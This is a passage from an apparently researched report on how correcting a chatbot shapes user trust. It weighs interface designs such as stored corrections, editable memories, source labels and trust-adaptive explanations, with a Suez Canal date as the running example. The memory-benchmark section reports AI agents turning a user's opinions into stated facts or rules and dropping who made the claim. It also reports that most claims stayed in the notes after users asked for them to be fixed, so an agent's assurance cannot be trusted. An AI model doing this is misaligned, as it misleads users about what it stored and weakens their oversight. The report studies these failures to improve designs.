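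Refining an answer is much broader than correcting an error, though, and the figures don't show which users did first, refine the answer or question Claude's reasoning. Some may have refined an answer because they had questioned the reasoning. Longer conversations also give people more chances to do both. In the report, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning when it produced something like a document or a program. They may have trusted the polished result more, or tested it outside the chat.

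Users can also rely heavily on a model they often correct. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, developers often objected to the agents' work, yet the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code grew from under 20% to over 50% within eight months. Developers may have relied on the agents more because the agents had improved or because the code was easy to test, so the trend does not show that correcting the agents made developers trust them.

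### Comparing people who correct with people who don't

People who correct a chatbot may know more or be more sceptical to begin with than people who don't. So if a study found that they also check its later answers more often, that would not be enough to conclude that correcting makes people more careful.

For example, imagine 100 experts, half of whom correct the chatbot, and 100 novices, of whom 10 do. Whether or not they made a correction, 60% of experts and 20% of novices check the next answer. Of the 60 people who made a correction, 32 will check (53%). Of the 140 who didn't, 48 will (34%). The 19-point difference comes entirely from the larger share of experts among those who correct. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if people mainly correct chatbots they already trust.

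Comparing a user's behaviour before and after a correction would control for differences between people, but not for changes in one person's situation. People may correct a chatbot when the task matters more to them, and check more for the same reason. The logs also don't record how accurate users think the chatbot is. If the Suez user accepts the answer about the shares without comment, they may trust it, they may have looked it up elsewhere, or they may not care.

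Researchers could randomly assign corrections to simulated users, which are language models playing a person. But Huang found that such users can react quite differently from real ones. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time, whether the chatbot had agreed or disagreed with it. Its pushback depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right, and it sometimes disputed the view it was supposed to hold. A simulated user that can already give the right year for the share purchase would be a poor substitute for a person who has to decide whether to believe the chatbot.

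## Interfaces that mark what the user taught the model

When a chatbot thanks a user for correcting the opening date of the Suez Canal, nothing on the screen shows where the new date came from or how long the chatbot will keep using it. Some designs help the chatbot keep following a correction, while others help the user judge what the correction has changed. Making corrections last could increase overrating, because a chatbot that never goes back to the wrong date, 1859, looks more like it has learned about the canal.

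| Design | Main purpose | Main tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correction records | Make the correction last | 36 students, with several features at once |
| Editable memories | Make it last and show what the system has stored | Mostly models |
| Source labels | Improve the user's estimate | Models |
| Fresh conversation | Improve the user's estimate | Models |
| Careful wording | Improve the user's estimate | People, but with different messages |
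| Prompts that respond to trust | Improve the user's decisions | Laypeople and doctors |

### Correction records

An application can store a correction outside the conversation and put it back into the prompt whenever the model needs it. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (Momeni and Hoeber, 2026) describes an academic search tool that does this. The tool groups a student's saved articles, and GPT-4o-mini summarises each group in bullet points that the student can edit. The tool stores every edit, and each time the model rewrites a summary, such as after the student saves another article, the prompt includes the stored edits and an instruction to use the student's wording exactly.

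A chatbot could do the same before every answer. The record for the Suez user might read "The canal opened in 1869, not 1859 (corrected by the user)". It would still reach the model after the original message had dropped out of the context, and it would be close to the new question.

The record would help the model answer whether ships could use the canal during the American Civil War, but it contains nothing about Britain's purchase of the shares. If the user had typed 1879 by mistake, the record would contain that error. A long list of records would also clutter the prompt, and extra text can lower a model's accuracy on other questions. The application could insert only the records relevant to the current question, but it would then have to recognise that a question about the Civil War depends on the canal's opening date.

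Momeni and Hoeber tested their tool on 36 computer science students, who researched security problems in internet routing in two sessions a week apart. Half used the editable summaries and half wrote their own notes. The students with summaries resumed the task faster in the second session (55 seconds versus 95) and mentioned more concepts in a final piece of writing (10.6 versus 8.1), but they drew fewer connections between them (2.7 versus 4.5). The summaries came with citations and a fact-checker as well as stored corrections, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one feature. It didn't measure how often the summaries followed the stored corrections, or how accurate the students thought the summaries were.

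In Momeni and Hoeber's study, students corrected more factual errors in the second session than in the first (an average of 2.1 against 1.2), so storing the old corrections did not stop the model from making new mistakes. During the first session, certainty about the topic rose by 0.27 points on a five-point scale among students with summaries, compared with 0.86 among those who wrote notes. The researchers suggest that the students with summaries may have been watching for errors. If so, inviting people to correct a model might make them warier of it rather than more trusting.

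### Saved memories that users can edit

Saved memory carries a correction into later chats, and some applications let users read, change and delete the notes. The Suez user might open the list and find "User says the Suez Canal opened in 1869". The list shows whether the application saved the correction and how it worded the note.

However, a list of notes doesn't show which ones the model is using. *MemoSync* (2026), a study of memory sidebars for coding agents, asked 12 developers whether they could tell which memory the agent was acting on and when they had discovered it was using an outdated one.

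Deleting a note may not be enough either, because the chatbot has usually repeated the information. In an example from *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026), a user asks an assistant to forget that they now own four bicycles. The researchers remove both the user's message and the assistant's reply, because the reply repeats the number. If a user had mistakenly "corrected" the date to 1879, the application would also have to delete the chatbot's reply thanking them.

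The July 2026 benchmark *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* measured how much harm a bad note can do. In one chat, a simulated user made a questionable claim, such as that nobody should ever throw away belongings to tidy a cluttered room. In a second chat, the user asked neutral questions, such as a request for a decluttering guide for clients. The agent could carry the claim into the second chat only by writing it down. Across 16 models and two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not. Even without a saved note, an answer can agree with the claim by chance or because the question invites it. The newest models relied on the claim less often overall, but a saved note still raised their rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

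In 38.8% of runs, the agent also recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning an opinion into a fact or a standing rule. In 25.0%, it left out who had made the claim. A note that reads "The Suez Canal opened in 1879" is more dangerous than one that begins "User says", because neither the model nor a user who rereads it months later can tell that nobody checked the date.

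The researchers then tried to stop one model, MiniMax-M3, from relying on the claim. The table shows how often its later answers on the same subject still did.

| Remedy, applied over two turns | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
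| The agent must treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking the agent to fix its notes worked better than taking the claim back. Across all subjects, two such requests cut the later failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9% in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in OpenClaw, slightly below the rate in runs where the agent had saved nothing. Yet about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. Perhaps the agents had added warnings beside these claims instead of removing them. A user could check this by opening the notes, but not by relying on the agent's assurance.

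Treating every note as unverified had the lowest failure rate, but the benchmark contained only claims the agent should have doubted. The same rule would also make the agent trust a correct date less. A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as two turns of editing, and it has the same drawback. The claims were also mostly opinions and preferences, which are more open to argument than facts such as the year a canal opened.

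### A visible record as a sign of learning

Showing people what a system has stored could raise their opinion of it. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites a study in which users judged chatbots with memory worse when the memory was invisible and better when it was displayed. The better judgments may be deserved, since a chatbot that remembers the right things is more useful. But a growing list titled "What I've learned" would encourage users to believe that the chatbot is becoming an expert.

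Some interfaces encourage this belief on purpose. *MemLens* (2026) describes a system that displays its stored memories as a tree and a word cloud, and lets users watch its answers become more relevant and consistent. Encouraging the belief may be fair for personal preferences, where each note can improve many answers. For the Suez user, a word cloud with "canal" in large letters would suggest knowledge that the model doesn't have.

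A visible record of a user's corrections can suggest that the model has learned, but a hidden one prevents the user from finding and removing mistakes. A visible record labelled with its source and limits ("You told me this date") might avoid both problems. An experiment could give three groups the same correction, one with a hidden record, one with a plain visible record and one with a visible record labelled as the user's own words, then ask each group to predict how many related questions the chatbot would get right.

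### Labels for the source of a statement

Answers could also label each statement as coming from the user, a retrieved document or the model's prior knowledge. If the Suez user asked again about the opening, the reply would read "1869 (from you)". If they asked about the shares, it would read "1875 (from the model's prior knowledge)". The second label matters more because it shows that the answer did not depend on the correction.

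The application can often identify the user's contribution by searching the transcript for the first message that mentions 1869. This works when the chatbot repeats the date, but not when it uses the date to reach a conclusion. If the chatbot writes that the canal was still closed when the Civil War ended, it has combined the user's date with information about the war from its training, so a single label would be misleading.

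One of the two main ways to find out where an answer came from is to remove parts of the context and see whether the answer changes. ContextCite removes many different combinations of passages and scores each passage by its effect on the answer. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested whether four such methods could separate knowledge in the context from knowledge in the weights. They trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity texts, then gave them a mixture of passages from that set and passages the models had not seen in this training. The best method classified 52% of the passages correctly, when guessing would get 50%.

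The methods failed because removing a passage makes little difference when the model can answer without it. The test included only questions that the trained models could already answer, so it provides little evidence about cases where the user supplies a fact the model lacks. If the model learned only the wrong date, 1859, removing the correction should bring that date back, and the user's message would get a high score. If the model had learned the right date but gave the wrong one by mistake, the message might get a low score even though it prompted the change.

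The other approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on this activity in three small open models to tell whether a model had read a name in a Wikipedia passage or, with the name removed, had recalled it. The best classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Part of this success came from the wording of the passages, since classifiers given only the text scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

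Accuracy was lower in harder tests. When a passage contained the right answer by coincidence, in an unrelated context, one of the simpler classifiers was right 72% of the time. When the context contradicted what the model knew, as a correction often does, it scored between 0.77 and 0.81. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a new classifier for each model. It identifies whether an answer came from the context or the model's weights, but doesn't distinguish a user's message from a retrieved document, so the application would still have to search the transcript.

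Even an accurate classifier would get many of its "from you" labels wrong if users supplied few of the facts. If one statement in ten came from the user and the classifier were right 95% of the time for both sources, about a third of those labels would be wrong. The opposite mistake is rarer but worse for the Suez user, because labelling 1869 as prior knowledge would credit the chatbot with knowledge it lacked.

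An answer can also be wrong even when its label is correct. Users could read "from the model's prior knowledge" as a warning or as a recommendation. Brink and colleagues call for tests of whether people find such labels useful. Labels on every sentence would also be tiring to read. A chatbot could show them only on topics where the user has corrected it, since users are most likely to misjudge its answers there.

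Momeni and Hoeber's fact-checker applies a related kind of label to each bullet point after comparing it with its cited sources. Two experts reviewed 60 of its verdicts and found that "supported" was right 91% of the time, but "contradicted" only 68% and "missing evidence" 63%. These percentages are at best approximate, because the experts reviewed 15 verdicts of each type, which cannot yield exactly these figures. Students accepted a correction in only about a third of the cases where they used the checker.

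### Whether a model can tell who said what

It would be simpler if the chatbot could label its own statements. The transcript marks who wrote each message, so the model has that information. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports an internal signal that separates a model's own messages from the user's. The experiment used a guessing game in which the model had to act differently depending on who had written a certain message, and changing the signal shifted its behaviour in the predicted direction.

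Models also judge an answer differently depending on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, placed in either the assistant's message or the user's. The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's message, by an average of 16, 18 or 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8, 11 or 22 points.

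This runs against the usual picture of chatbots that defer to the user, and it affects how to interpret a chatbot's confidence after a correction. Once the chatbot repeats 1869, the date is in its own message. If the user then asks how sure it is, it may express more confidence than if the date were only in the user's message, although it has no more evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting the answer as the user's brought confidence closer to accuracy. A developer could do this behind the scenes before displaying a confidence figure. That figure would still be too high, because even when the answers appeared as the user's, the models' confidence in a question's four options added up to between 135% and 243% instead of 100%.

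A model may react differently to two speakers and still be unable to identify where a fact came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test of this ability, in which a model sees some word pairs in full, completes others itself and must later identify which words it produced. The paper warns that a model that fails at this could present its own mistakes as facts from the user. In the Suez chat, such a model might write "as you mentioned, Britain bought the shares in 1878" when the user never mentioned that year. Until models pass such tests reliably, a label based on the stored transcript is safer than the model's own account.

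### Asking again in a fresh conversation

A user can open a new chat, without any new software, and ask when the canal opened. If the chatbot answers 1859, the user can see that the correction had no effect outside the first conversation. An application could offer the same check as a button that repeats a question without the earlier conversation. This works on the same principle as removing a passage from the context, but it produces an answer anyone can understand instead of a score.

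Tran used fresh chats in the same way, to find out which facts a model had in its weights. The interface should show the fresh answer beside the corrected one, as information about the model, and not replace it, as the safeguard that Dutta and colleagues tested did.

The check can mislead if the application has saved the date to memory, because the new chat will then start with the answer and the user may conclude that the model has learned it permanently. In the benchmark of agents with memory, the second chat also started without the earlier transcript, but notes from the first chat strongly influenced it. The user therefore has to turn memory off or use a temporary chat that doesn't read it.

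If the chatbot gives 1875 for the share purchase both in the original conversation and in a fresh one, the answer probably doesn't depend on the correction, but it could still be wrong. To find out, the user has to look up the date, and then they no longer need the chatbot's answer.

The check is more useful for judging the chatbot's general knowledge of a topic. Suppose the Suez user's estimate has fallen to 73% after the wrong date, as in the earlier Beta example. They then ask five questions about the canal and verify the answers. If the chatbot gets two right, the estimate should fall to 10/16, or about 63%. Few people will do this for a casual question, but someone who plans to rely on a chatbot for a whole project might.

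### Wording that accepts a correction

A chatbot can accept a correction without suggesting that it has learned anything beyond it. Instead of "Thank you, I've learned something new about the Suez Canal!", it could say, "You're right, it opened in 1869. I'll use that date in this chat." The user then knows which fact the chatbot has accepted and how long it will use it. If the application also saves a note, the chatbot should say so, because the correction will then affect later chats.

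The wording probably matters. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, the update message raised people's trust, while in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence. Neither study tested a reply that limits the scope of a correction, so we can only guess at its effect on neighbouring questions.

A stronger reply might add, "This doesn't make my other answers about the canal more reliable," but that would be wrong for questions that follow from the date, which the chatbot can now answer better. It would also be wrong if the user had corrected a general mistake, such as confusing miles with kilometres. The chatbot could then reasonably say that it will use kilometres from now on. People would probably stop reading the warning if it followed every correction. It may work best in the next answer on the same topic, where the chatbot could say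 that it hasn't checked the year of the share purchase.

### Prompts that respond to trust

The last design reacts to how much the user trusts the system, whatever the cause. Srinivasan and Thomason tested it in *Adjust for Trust* (2026) with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice, made a final decision, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

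Doctors' trust in the AI influenced their next decision. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses after first choosing a different one, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Reasons in favour reduced the rejection of good advice by 13% to 31%, and reasons against reduced the acceptance of bad advice by 10% to 23%. People's final decisions became more accurate in both cases. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and sometimes made decisions worse.

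Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also helped when their trust was high. Showing the message "The AI is thinking..." when their trust was low did not help. In a smaller test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, 30 people received the adaptive explanations and 30 did not. At moments of high trust, people who received the explanations accepted 42.4% of wrong answers, compared with 56.4% for those who did not.

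This is the best evidence that an interface can reduce overreliance, but participants never corrected the AI, and the researchers measured decisions rather than estimates of accuracy. The design may also miss most of the overrating that a correction causes, because a user who estimates the AI's accuracy at 75% when the estimate should be 73% is unlikely to rate their trust above 8. The thresholds also don't account for how good the AI is, though high trust in an excellent system is justified. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future work compare trust with the system's actual reliability.

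The chatbot would also need an estimate of how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the record of each session, including how often the AI had been right and how confident it had been. Their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and no method identified moments of high or low trust well. An ordinary chat would provide even less information, because the system rarely gets feedback on whether its answers were right. It could ask for a rating after every reply, but few users would tolerate that for long. Asking only after a correction would annoy them less, and the question could be more specific, such as how likely they think it is that the next answer about the canal will be right.
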